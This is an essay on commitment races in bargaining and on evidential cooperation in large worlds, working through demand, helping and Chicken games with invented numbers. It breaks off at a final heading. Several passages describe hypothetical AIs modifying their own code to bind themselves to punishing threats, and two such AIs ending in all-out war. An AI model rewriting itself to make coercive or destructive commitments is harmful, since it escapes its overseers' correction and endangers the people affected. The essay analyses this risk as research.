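# Commitment races and evidential cooperation in large worlds

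## Commitment, correlation and cooperation without contact

In a commitment race, each of several agents gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, so they all commit too early and with too little thought. Writers on decision theory described this problem for agents that bargain by predicting one another, such as programs that can read each other's code. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld proposed in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), works differently. Agents too far apart ever to meet or exchange a signal help each other's values, because each takes its own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose. Early commitment can ruin a bargain between agents that predict each other, but does it also threaten cooperation between agents that are merely similar?

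Almost no one has addressed that question directly. Most relevant work is about commitment or ECL but not both, and both literatures use a few ideas from decision theory.

### Commitment and the demand game

A commitment is a choice made now that fixes what an agent will do later, whatever it then learns or prefers. An agent committed to holding out for a large share must keep doing so even if it begins to harm the agent, whereas one that merely intends to hold out can change its mind. Others who know about the commitment have to plan around it.

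In this example, which uses invented numbers, two agents must divide ten units of something they both want. Each claims either 5 (a fair claim) or 8 (a high claim). If one claims high and the other fair, the first gets 8 and the other gets the remaining 2. If both claim high, the claims add up to more than ten and neither agent gets anything. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the agent whose choices label the rows.

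| | Other claims fair | Other claims high |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim fair** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Claim high** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

An agent does better with a high claim if the other makes a fair one (8 rather than 5), and with a fair claim if the other makes a high one (2 rather than 0). Neither claim is always best, so the outcome depends heavily on what each agent knows about the other. Suppose one agent has already committed to a high claim and the other sees it. The second agent may find this outrageous, but it can now get only 2 or 0, so it does best to accept 2, which leaves 8 for the agent that was seen to commit first.

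The result is different if neither agent can see what the other has done. An agent that puts the chance of facing a high claim at *p* expects 8(1 − *p*) from claiming high and 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p* from claiming fair, so the high claim looks better whenever *p* is below 3/5. If both agents reason this way and bind themselves to the high claim, they get nothing. Their commitments are incompatible, meaning that the agents cannot carry them all out and everyone gets a poor outcome. This can happen in a race, but also between agents in no hurry, if they bind themselves to different ideas of a fair share.

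An agent can "see" another's commitments without contact if it can predict the other agent well enough. For this reason, *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) takes "first" to refer to the order in which agents learn about each other rather than to clock time.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

The second running example is a helping game. Each of two agents can give up 1 unit of payoff so that the other gains 3, and they choose once, without communicating.

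| | Other helps | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Refuse** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Refusing leaves an agent better off by 1 whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if both refuse. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the textbook advice is to refuse.

Now suppose the two agents are near-copies. They think in the same way, face the same problem, and differ only in ways that don't bear on it, such as how well they play basketball. Neither can influence the other, as before. But if one of them reasons its way to helping, it would be odd for it to expect the other to have refused, since the other reasons in the same way from the same facts.

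Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, including news about others' choices. Let *a* be the probability that the other helps given that I help, and *b* the probability that the other helps given that I refuse. Helping then has an expected value of 3*a* − 1, and refusing has an expected value of 3*b*. With perfect correlation, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so helping nets 2 and refusing nets 0. Helping is still better under a much weaker correlation, as long as *a* − *b* is more than 1/3, which is the cost of helping divided by the benefit. Oesterheld derives the same kind of threshold for a case in which the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, where the benefit to the other agent has to be more than 5/3 times the cost. In the helping game the benefit is three times the cost, so with these probabilities helping has an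 expected value of 1.4 and refusing has 0.6.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects. My helping does not cause the other agent to help, so if I follow CDT, I use the same probability *r* that the other helps for both of my options. Helping is worth 3*r* − 1 and refusing is worth 3*r*, so I refuse. My near-copy does the same, and we both get nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, which takes the causal side, describes cooperation between such psychological twins as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does not help produce one.

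The *correlation between decisions* that matters to EDT is the degree to which one agent's choice is evidence, by its own lights, about another agent's choice. This is different from a frequency in past cases, and the difference matters for a common objection to EDT. Suppose that some inherited condition causes both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smokers get more cancer, so choosing to smoke looks like evidence of cancer, and EDT seems to advise against it. Most people find that advice absurd. Defenders of EDT answer that the smoker already feels the desire to smoke, and that once she has taken the desire into account, acting on it tells her nothing more about whether she will get cancer. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024), a collection of replies to common objections, includes this answer under its usual name, the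 tickle defence. If the defence works, it does so because what an agent already knows can remove the evidence its choice would otherwise provide.

Philosophers remain divided between CDT and EDT. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes. A follower of CDT takes both, since that adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds. A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it holds $1,000,000. Bourget and Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers about the problem in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 who took a position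 or called themselves undecided favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Among the 48 decision theorists in that group, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

Most decision theorists side with CDT on Newcomb's problem, its best-known test, and anyone who builds on EDT has to accept that. The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so leave richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Some of them add, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that a rational person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is still a mistake when the time comes.

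That concession brings commitment back in. Oesterheld imagines an agent who learns in the morning that a powerful being will copy it overnight and have the copies play a cooperation game the next day. Even a strict follower of CDT should spend the day binding itself to cooperate, because whatever it makes of itself now will cause what every copy does tomorrow. The reasoning gives out, though, when the similar agents already exist. Nothing I resolve today causes the decisions of someone who resembles me in a distant galaxy. Commitment therefore gets a causal theorist part of the way to cooperating with copies, and almost none of the way to ECL. (Oesterheld allows an exception for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which a person's future branches descend from the person who made the resolution.)

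There is also an argument for acting on EDT without believing it. MacAskill and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that if EDT is true, a choice is evidence about what every correlated agent does, so the stakes are far higher than they would be under CDT. Someone who gives EDT only a modest chance of being true might therefore still act on it. Nguyen and Aldred repeat the argument, but they are uneasy about using it when a person finds EDT close to absurd. They would rather argue that nobody should be that confident in CDT, which seems a more solid basis.

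### How cooperation across a large universe would work

Oesterheld started from a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter. Answering "C" adds $2 to the payoff of each of the others, and answering "D" adds $5 to one's own. Each person gets $38 if everyone answers C and $5 if everyone answers D. In the version Oesterheld uses, the letter also says that the recipients think alike about odd problems of this sort. Hofstadter held that such people should answer C, since the reasoning that leads one of them to C leads them all to it, and he called the idea superrationality. When he ran a game of this kind with twenty friends, fourteen defected.

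Oesterheld does not expect superrationality to matter much between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide, and few of them reason this way. He claims that it starts to matter once we take seriously how large the universe may be, though the argument from there to cooperation requires several assumptions.

The argument requires a universe with a great many agents that we can never reach. A spatially infinite universe would meet this condition, as would the universes described by several other cosmological theories. Oesterheld uses the word "multiverse" for all of them. A large number of agents makes up for weak correlation with each one. Suppose that my helping raises the probability that each of a billion distant agents helps by only one percentage point. If I help, I should then expect ten million more of them to help. The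 argument still largely holds if 99.99% of all agents have never heard of the idea and do not correlate with me at all, provided that enough others remain.

Those others must also want different things. If every agent that reasoned as I do shared my values, we would have nothing to trade, since each of us would already be doing what the rest wanted. Oesterheld argues that a decision theory concerns how to pursue goals and leaves open which goals to have. He mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, two writers who agree that non-causal considerations matter but have very different values. Two people are a small sample, so the example is better evidence that agents can reason alike and have different values than it is of how often they do. Oesterheld grants that reasoning and values may well be linked in practice, but he thinks the link is very unlikely to be strong enough to undermine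 the idea.

The agents also need universe-wide values, meaning that they care about what happens in places they cannot causally affect. A person who wants less suffering, wherever it occurs, gains when there is less of it in a galaxy she will never visit, but a person who wants only her own comfort does not. Many agents will fail this condition. Oesterheld observes that most people would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give rather little to distant strangers, and even strangers on the other side of the Earth are much closer than anyone in such a galaxy.

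Agents can therefore cooperate by acting in their own regions. In Oesterheld's example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a region where little of it is left. She can remove a bit more, for a gain of 1 by her own values, or help create a flourishing society full of art and science, for a gain of 100 by the values of agents elsewhere. A distant agent who cares about art and interesting things lives in a region with plenty of both, but also a lot of suffering that this agent could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, the first agent's decision to promote the other's values gives her evidence that the other also decides to promote hers. Helping to create the flourishing society thus serves the distant agent's values directly, and serves her own by indicating that suffering is being relieved in a region she cannot affect.

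This is the helping game at a distance. "Paying 1" means giving up a little by one's own values in one's own region, and "giving 3" means producing a larger gain there by someone else's values. The agents send each other nothing, so the agent I help need not be the one that helps me. I might benefit the values of an agent that can do nothing for mine and still have reason to expect help from a third agent in a position like my own.

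The helping game offers only one way to help, but real agents would have many, some of which would favour one set of values over another. Cooperating agents would therefore need a compromise, meaning a particular division of gains to aim at. Oesterheld proposes that they all act as if they had adopted the same goal, a weighted sum of everybody's goals, with weights chosen so that each agent gains equally. They would also have to guess roughly what the others value, without being able to ask.

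Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, and the name ECL came later. ECL does not require EDT, since several other non-causal decision theories also favour helping a near-copy, but EDT's reasoning is the easiest to write down.

### Prediction-based acausal trade

"Acausal trade" sometimes means any cooperation without contact, but more often it means an exchange in which each agent predicts the other and does its part on the condition that the other does too. Nguyen and Aldred sum up its logic as "I do this thing for you if you do this other thing for me." In ECL, I do my part because my doing it is evidence that you do the same, not on the condition that you do.

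The helping game illustrates the difference. Suppose that one agent adopts the policy of helping exactly when it predicts that a second agent will help, and that the second agent can tell. Helping then brings the second agent help in return and nets it 2, while refusing brings refusal and nets it 0. It does better by helping even if the two agents are nothing alike, so long as the predictions are good. However, each agent must work out what the other will do before deciding, while the other's decision depends on its own. Oesterheld cites a 2014 result by Barasz and colleagues in which programs with access to each other's source code sometimes escape this loop and cooperate. ECL does not need the mutual modelling, because similarity already supplies the correlation. For that reason he thinks humans could practise it now, whereas discussions of acausal trade mostly concern superintelligent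 machines.

An agent that trades by prediction bases its actions on what it predicts about its partner, which gives the partner a reason to become the sort of agent that draws a favourable response. This works out well in the helping game, where the way to draw help is to be helpful, but badly in the demand game, where an agent that will yield to a high claim it foresees gives its partner a reason to commit to one. Writers disagree about whether ECL and prediction-based trade are separate mechanisms, and Oesterheld himself suggests that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade.

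### Updateless agents

An agent doing ECL relies on its choice being evidence about what others choose, and it can lose that evidence by learning what they chose. If I learn for certain that my near-copy in the helping game has refused, the chance that it helps is zero whatever I do, so I lose 1 by helping and gain nothing. If I learn that it has helped, I get 2 by helping and 3 by refusing. In both cases, refusing is now the better choice under EDT as well as CDT. In Oesterheld's story, a postal worker tells every player in Hofstadter's game what the others will do. Each player would gain from being the only one to know, but when they all know, they all defect, and predictions of defection come true.

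One response is to be an *updateless agent*, which follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations, even when an observation makes another act look better. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. If the coin lands tails, an ordinary agent keeps its money, since paying can no longer gain it anything. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

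Such an agent still uses what it learns. If it bites into an apple that tastes foul, it throws the apple away, because the best policy includes throwing away foul apples. It differs from other agents only in the unusual cases where being known, or likely, to respond to a piece of information itself leaves it worse off. The helping game with reports is one of these cases. Before any report arrives, the policy of helping regardless of the report is worth 2 if a near-copy will settle on the same policy, and the policy of refusing regardless is worth 0, so two updateless near-copies keep helping.

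Nearly everyone can see the sense in committing to pay if one can do so before the coin lands. It is harder to explain why an agent that made no such commitment should pay afterwards. Oesterheld thinks it should, but calls the arguments that do not appeal to prior commitment non-obvious and not well established. An updateless agent does not need a prior commitment. It works out what it would have committed to and does that, so it acts as though it had committed in advance on every question, including those it had never considered.

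## The case that early commitment is dangerous

*The Commitment Races problem* gave the worry its name. Kokotajlo described his claims in it as "vaguely stated and weakly held", but in a note added in September 2020 he called the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about. Each step of his short argument sounds reasonable on its own.

It concerns agents he calls consequentialists, in a narrower sense than moral philosophers use. Such an agent chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its available options, regardless of how those options came about. If a partner has rigged the situation so that yielding is the least bad choice left, the agent yields, however malicious the rigging was.

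Kokotajlo concludes from this that consequentialists are cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, and bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating. For example, in the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses, and if neither swerves they crash. A driver who visibly rips out the steering wheel has won, provided that the other driver cares only about what happens next.

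People rarely live like this, partly because of reputation. A child who hands over lunch money today will face the same demand tomorrow, so even a child who cares only about consequences has a reason to refuse. Kokotajlo accepts this for ordinary stakes, but thinks it fails when the stakes are high enough or reputation counts for little. He adds that the advantage of committing first can survive even in repeated dealings, and cites the folk theorem. Roughly, it shows that when patient players meet repeatedly, threats of punishment can sustain almost any division that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. This only partly supports his claim. An 8–2 split could last, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the agent with the 8 would be the one that committed first.

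An agent that knows all this about itself and its partner has a reason to commit quickly, because whichever of them learns of the other's commitment before making its own will give in. It also has a reason to wait, because more thought is likely to produce a better commitment. Kokotajlo claims that the reason to hurry makes agents commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns, a pot grows with each turn, and either player can end the game by taking the larger share. Both would do well to let the pot grow, but each does better by stopping one turn before the other would. Players who apply this reasoning to every turn, from the last back to the first, end the game on the first turn.

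Kokotajlo argues that an agent may make foolish commitments before it becomes clever enough to see what is wrong with them. It is under pressure to commit from early on, when it knows little about the world or about other agents, and its wiser later self has to live with the result. This is his answer to the objection that agents clever enough to worry about would not make commitments whose flaws a human reader can see. Another objection is that an agent persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for every other argument of that form, and so would never be capable of much harm. Kokotajlo has less to say about this objection, which he hopes is right but would not count on.

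### Being first without a clock

Two agents that never exchange a signal cannot race in the ordinary sense. On Kokotajlo's account, though, each agent has its own timeline of what it learns and chooses, and the race depends on whether it commits to a choice before or after learning about the other's.

Suppose that one agent lived a billion years ago and another is alive now, in a region that no signal from the first will ever reach. The older agent used enormous computing power to work out in detail how agents like the younger one behave. It foresaw that the younger agent would bind itself to a high claim without considering who else might exist. Being a consequentialist, the older agent settled for the small share. The younger agent therefore gained the advantage of committing first, even though it made its commitment a billion years later.

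Ignorance helped the younger agent, because it could not yield to the older agent's demands without having worked out what they were. More thought might have lost it this advantage. Commitment races are therefore worse when agents bargain by predicting each other than in ordinary negotiation, where people can usually think for as long as they like without finding out what the other side has signed. An agent that predicts its partner learns about the partner's commitments just by thinking about what the partner would probably do, or even about which strategies game theory favours for agents in the partner's position. Kokotajlo adds that many others may be observing the agent's thoughts and basing their decisions on them. The agent cannot bluff these observers, and it is under constant pressure to commit before it thinks any longer.

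### What a race costs in the demand game

Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but the invented ones in the demand game show how the incentive works and the losses it causes. Suppose each agent can either commit to the high claim without knowing what the other has done, or wait and find out whether the other has committed. An agent that waits takes the remaining 2 if the other has committed. If neither has, they settle on 5 each.

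If *p* is now the chance that the other agent commits, the calculation is the same as for unseen claims. Committing has an expected value of 8(1 − *p*) and waiting has an expected value of 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, so committing is better when *p* is below 0.6.

There are two stable outcomes in which one agent always commits and the other always waits, for payoffs of 8 and 2. These are unfair but waste nothing. However, two agents in identical positions that know nothing about each other cannot settle which of them commits. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each commits with probability 0.6. Both agents then commit in 36% of pairs and get nothing. In 48% of pairs one commits and the other waits, and in 16% both wait and share equally. Each agent's expected payoff is 3.2 whether it commits or waits, compared with 5 if both always waited.

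Clashes account for the whole loss, since 36% of ten units is 3.6, or 1.8 for each agent. An agent cannot avoid the loss by always waiting. If others still commit 60% of the time, its expected payoff is still 3.2 units.

A great deal depends on how much a committed agent claims. The same calculation for other high claims gives these results:

| High claim | Left for the other | Chance that each commits | Pairs that clash | Each agent expects |
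|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

Agents that could choose the size of their claims would have a reason to move down this table. A larger claim earns more from a partner that waited, and it loses no more against one that has also claimed over half. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, finds the extreme version of this result in a model where two players bargain over a surplus. Each player either stays flexible or pays a cost to commit to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and both get nothing if their commitments are incompatible. In the one-shot game, players who commit always demand the entire surplus. Pei mainly studies repeated bargaining, where past agreements become the status quo for later ones, but agents that deal once and never meet have no past agreements.

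So far the model leaves out the harm from haste, which is the other half of Kokotajlo's complaint. Suppose an agent that commits early does so in ignorance and loses 1 unit on average as a result. With the high claim back at 8, each agent now commits 40% of the time, 16% of pairs clash, and each agent expects 3.8, compared with 3.2 without the loss. The agents do better because the prospect of this loss makes them commit less often. But committing stops being worthwhile altogether only when the loss is at least 3, which is what an agent gains by getting 8 instead of 5. Someone who thinks sensible agents would be too wary of the unknown to bind themselves is therefore assuming that the loss from ignorance is large compared with the gain from committing first.

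All these figures rest on the assumption that *p*, a fact about the other agent, is the same whether or not the first agent commits. That seems reasonable for agents that predict each other but are otherwise unalike.

### Two ideas of fairness

Early commitments can also end badly when nobody is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and commitment races, and each then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are well-known proposals for dividing gains, but they can recommend different divisions. Many years later the AIs meet, learn about each other, and end up in all-out war.

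For example, suppose one rule gives the first agent six of the ten units and the other gives each agent five. The first agent insists on six and the second on five. Their claims total 11, only one more than there is to divide, and neither agent is asking for more than it thinks is fair. In the demand game, an agent that makes a fair claim accepts whatever a high claim leaves, but these two have bound themselves not to accept less than they claimed, so they would get nothing. In Kokotajlo's example they do even worse, because each has also bound itself to punish the other.

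The agents' haste makes this more likely. With more thought, each might have noticed that an honest agent could hold the other view, and allowed for that. But the example doesn't show that haste is necessary, since two agents that deliberated for a century could still settle on different rules.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that people often disagree about fairness, yet brutal threats and destructive fights are rather rare today. He gives several reasons to expect AI to be different. An AI could bind itself to something devastating by altering its own code, which no human can do at will. Others would find its commitments easier to believe, especially if they can predict it. It might be harder to retaliate against. It might also care less about its reputation, if it doesn't expect to live among powerful agents that would exploit any sign of weakness. He adds that people do sometimes fight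 ruinous wars, particularly where there is no government over them. He also recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how that would have gone if she could have bound herself to do it.

These were conjectures, and Kokotajlo was not certain the problem was a big one, but he thought the stakes justified a lot more work on it. In his view, if an AI shared human values but got into fights across the multiverse with other value systems, people might wish they had built one that cared only about paperclips.

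### Why capable agents might still risk a clash

Very capable agents may still end up in conflict, even though both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division a fight would produce. DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a strategy can be good *ex ante*, given what the agent knew when it chose, and still turn out badly *ex post*. In the demand game, an agent that puts the chance of meeting a committed partner at 0.3 expects 5.6 from committing and 4.1 from waiting. Committing is then not a mistake, even though the agent will get nothing three times in ten if its estimate is right.

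DiGiovanni distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that can lead to conflict. The first is about private information. Two sides could avoid a fight by dividing the prize in proportion to their chances of winning it, but each has a reason to exaggerate its chances, and the other may be unable to check. The second is about commitments. Even if both sides know that they would rather not fight, they still have to choose among many divisions that both prefer to fighting, including some that give one side nearly everything. Each side can gain by fixing its demand before it learns the other's.

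He doesn't expect greedy demands to be the norm. They are riskier than fair demands because fewer kinds of agents will accept them, and he expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole. But he thinks it is overconfident to assume that agents with very different values will all find greedy demands too risky.

### Updateless agents can clash too

An updateless agent acts as though it had committed in advance, so it seems to have no need to hurry. It could decide late, with the wisdom it has gained since, and still have the advantages of an early commitment.

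DiGiovanni grants part of this. Such an agent need not be stuck with a foolish demand it chose only because it had not yet thought of another impartial way to share. But he thinks even this requires two big assumptions. The agent must reason updatelessly at the critical moment, although ordinary updating serves it well in the vast majority of its other decisions. Other agents must also believe that it reasons this way, and they may well doubt it.

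Even if both assumptions hold, two updateless agents will avoid making their claims depend on each other's whenever they expect that dependence to weaken their position. DiGiovanni points out that this puts them back in a game of Chicken in which both drivers choose at once. Each agent has more reason to be aggressive the more it expects the other to give way, and nothing guarantees that their expectations match.

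In the demand game, the outcome can depend heavily on those expectations. If both agents start out believing that 70% of others will yield to a commitment, they value a policy of claiming high whatever they later learn at 5.6 and a flexible policy at 4.1, so both commit to claiming high. They then learn about each other and can see that they will clash. An ordinary agent would take the 2 at this point, but the updateless agents follow the policy that looked best beforehand and get nothing. If both had started out believing that only 30% of others would yield, they would have valued the high claim at 2.4 and the flexible policy at 2.9, stayed flexible, and got 5 each. Being updateless doesn't determine which of these beliefs an agent should start with.

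An updateless agent still learns, but it decides in advance which of its choices may depend on what it learns. If its claim depends on its partner's commitments, the partner can exploit this, but otherwise the agent will sometimes end up in a clash that it could foresee. It can't avoid this dilemma by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything it had learned, including the partner's commitments.

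Becoming updateless may itself be a way of racing to commit. Kokotajlo compares it to making many commitments at once, and argues that consequentialists have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. When he first came across the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he now says he is glad he had no way to bind himself.

### Conditional commitments and the problem of matching

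Perhaps agents could avoid the danger by making conditional commitments, which bind an agent to an action only if the other agent has committed in a suitable way. These work very well for some problems. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes commitment games, in which each player first makes a commitment and then acts. In a prisoner's dilemma, no unconditional commitment by one side will bring about mutual cooperation. In the helping game, for example, an agent that commits to helping no matter what lets the other refuse and collect 3. But if each agent can commit to helping on condition that the other does too, mutual help becomes a stable outcome.

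DiGiovanni mentions a classic program of this kind, which cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Followers of CDT can also use it, as long as the programs actually read each other, because the commitment then causally affects what the other program does.

The helping game is what DiGiovanni calls a collective action problem. Both agents prefer mutual help to mutual refusal and lack only a way to reach it. The demand game is a bargaining problem. Splits of 5–5, 8–2 and 2–8 all use up the ten units, but the agents disagree about which to aim for. A conditional commitment can make the fair split stable, for instance if each agent binds itself to claim 5 when the other has made the same commitment and 8 when it has not. But an 8–2 split is just as stable if one agent commits to 8 unconditionally and the other learns of this before committing to anything.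 Agents still have to choose their conditions under the same pressure to be early. They could add exceptions for partners with a different but reasonable idea of fairness, but finding the right exceptions takes a lot of thought about possible partners, which puts an agent behind in the race.

Even the helping game can involve bargaining. DiGiovanni notes that a prisoner's dilemma can become a bargaining problem when the players can coordinate their choices using a shared random device. Suppose one agent commits to help only when a coin they can both see lands heads, and only if the second agent commits to helping every time. If the second agent agrees, the first expects a payoff of 2.5 and the second expects 0.5. A consequentialist that foresaw this commitment would agree if its only alternative was mutual refusal, which would give it 0.

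A popular proposal, defended by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to commit to a fair share and reject unfair offers often enough that a partner gains nothing by making them. DiGiovanni replies that this works if the partner adapts to the policy, but that the agent can't be sure the partner will. The agent itself refuses to adapt to its partner, to avoid being exploited. The partner may have refused to adapt for the same reason and committed to a greedier policy.

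The proposal would also work if nearly all agents arrived at the same policy independently. DiGiovanni doubts that they would. Agents with the same ideal decision theory can still differ in how they model a situation, which evidence they find most important, and how they approximate the ideal. He also doubts that they would converge on one best way to bargain, because how well a method works depends on the other bargainers. Two very capable agents could still bargain differently if they had different histories or different expectations about whom they will meet.

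### When agents have a reason to race

A commitment race can occur only if the parties want different outcomes. Two friends might be equally happy to meet at the station or in the park. If they commit to different places, they will miss each other, so their commitments can be incompatible, but neither gains by being the one who chooses.

At least one agent must also choose in response to a commitment it has seen or predicted. Suppose that the two agents in the demand game write their claims in sealed envelopes, and neither can predict the other. They may both claim high and get nothing, but neither gains anything by committing to a number on Monday if it could write the same number on Friday. An agent that could look in the other's envelope first should do so. Under the rules of the game, it could then answer a fair claim with a high one and get 8 instead of 5, or answer a high claim with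 a fair one and get 2 instead of 0. Knowing the other's claim hurts an agent only when the other can tell that the agent will act on that knowledge.

Finally, an agent must be able to gain by committing before it learns the others' choices. It needs some means of binding itself, which the toddler lacked. The advantage of going first must outweigh the harm done by haste, and enough partners must still be open to yielding. In the demand game, if haste does no harm, more than 40% of them must be. The agent's decision to commit must also not be too strong a sign that its partner has committed, because a clash would then be more likely if the agent commits. DiGiovanni sees no compelling reason to think that bargaining AIs would have decision procedures linked so strongly that a greedy demand by one implies a greedy demand by the other. However, ECL applies only to agents whose decisions are linked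 to some degree.

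## The case that capable agents can avoid the harm

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to *The Commitment Races problem* on the grounds that a race needs somebody who gives in. He thinks agents race to commit only if they "act like idiots" when facing a partner that seems committed. If an agent treats a demand the same way whether it came early or late, its partners have no reason to hurry. Others accept that agents may race, and look for arrangements under which a clash would do little damage.

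### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

Yudkowsky's example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Rejection leaves both with nothing. Suppose he is dividing $10 and considers $5 each fair, but his partner threatens to reject anything less than $6. If he always gave in, partners would do well to demand $6, or even $9. Refusing every such demand would remove that incentive, but he would get nothing from any partner who insisted on $6 anyway. So he gives in with a probability slightly below 5/6. The partner then expects slightly less than $5 (5/6 of $6) and would have done better to ask for a fair share. Making the demand earlier doesn't help the partner, because Yudkowsky's chance of giving in depends only on how much the partner demands.

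In a work of fiction, Yudkowsky has children learn a fuller version of this policy while dividing twelve sweets. A child offered five accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. A child offered four accepts with a probability a little further below 6/8, so greedier proposals earn the proposer less on average. The children don't refuse out of revenge, since the proposer may honestly have a different idea of what is fair, especially if one child worked harder for the sweets. Refusing only occasionally leaves room for the two ideas to converge. The two AIs that insisted on six and five of ten units would clash about one time in six, instead of every time, if the one that favoured an equal split followed this policy.

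In the demand game, an agent using this policy accepts a claim of 8 slightly less than 5/8 of the time, which cuts the demander's expected payoff from 8 to just under 5. The agent's own expected payoff also falls, from 2 if it always accepted to just under 1.25, because it gets nothing when it refuses.

Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how many demanders respond to the policy. Suppose that some agents who would like to demand 8 first check how their partner responds to such demands, and demand 5 instead if demanding 8 wouldn't get them more. The rest have already committed to 8. An agent that always yields gets 2 from both groups. An agent that uses Yudkowsky's policy gets 5 from those who check and 1.25 from those who don't, so it does better on average if more than a fifth of them check. The table gives the figures for other demands and for an agent that always refuses.

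| Demand | Chance of accepting, just under | Refuser expects from a committed demander | Share that must check | Share that must check if the agent always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 3.33 instead of 4 | 40% | 80% |
| 7 | 71% | 2.14 instead of 3 | 30% | 60% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 1.25 instead of 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 9 | 56% | 0.56 instead of 1 | 10% | 20% |

With these numbers, the policy needs only half as many responsive partners as outright refusal does, and the larger the demand, the fewer it needs.

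Because the policy is lenient, it deters only demanders who know whom they are facing. An agent that must commit without knowing this gets almost as much from a refuser as if it had claimed 5, and gets 3 more than that from someone who yields. If nobody else has committed, demanding 8 does better than claiming 5 as long as more than a few partners yield. If refusers refused every time, demanding 8 would do worse once they made up more than three eighths of the population.

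When a clash would be a disaster, a small chance of refusing to yield is enough to deter an opponent from committing first. Suppose that in Chicken each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5 and the other loses 1, and a fair coin toss for who swerves is worth 2 to each. If a driver swerves for a committed opponent 97% of the time, that opponent gets 1.85 on average, which is less than the coin toss is worth. However, the driver's own expected loss against a committed opponent is nearly 4, compared with 1 from always swerving.

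### Demanders who have already committed

DiGiovanni's objection concerns the demanders who don't check. Some partners may already have committed to demanding 8 to avoid being exploited, which is also why the refuser adopted its policy.

He doubts that capable agents would converge on one idea of fairness, especially in lopsided situations, where several divisions can look like the natural one. Common knowledge would help, but agents in a commitment race choose their policies before they have it.

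Another critic suggested that the partner could apply Yudkowsky's trick to ideas of fairness themselves, punishing an agent according to how far its idea of fairness is from the partner's own. An agent that responds to incentives would then adopt the partner's idea. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently capable agents would not let the outcome depend on who is more sophisticated. He would refuse every offer below $9 from an opponent who did play that way, so that extra sophistication could not help the opponent. The critic granted that a superintelligence could do this, but asked why most of them would, since an agent that refuses $1 loses the dollar. A young superintelligence also has a reason to be stubborn if it thinks most others are simulating it and adapting to what they find.

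I find no answer to this in Yudkowsky's side of the exchange.

But he agreed that there is a structural problem he did not know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution would need.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar predicament in 1984. Two people share an island. One has a bomb and becomes someone who always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The other escapes by visibly becoming someone who ignores all threats, which leaves the bomber nothing to gain from threatening him. One day the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The other ignores him, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become someone who ignores threats but irrational to ignore that particular one. Yudkowsky would disagree with the second claim, but on either view the policy of ignoring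 threats fails when the person making the threat doesn't take the policy into account.

Probabilistic refusal doesn't work between agents linked only by correlation, because they can't observe or predict each other. The refuser has to know what its partner demands, and the partner has to foresee the refusal to be deterred by it.

### Kokotajlo's later optimism and Wei Dai's doubts

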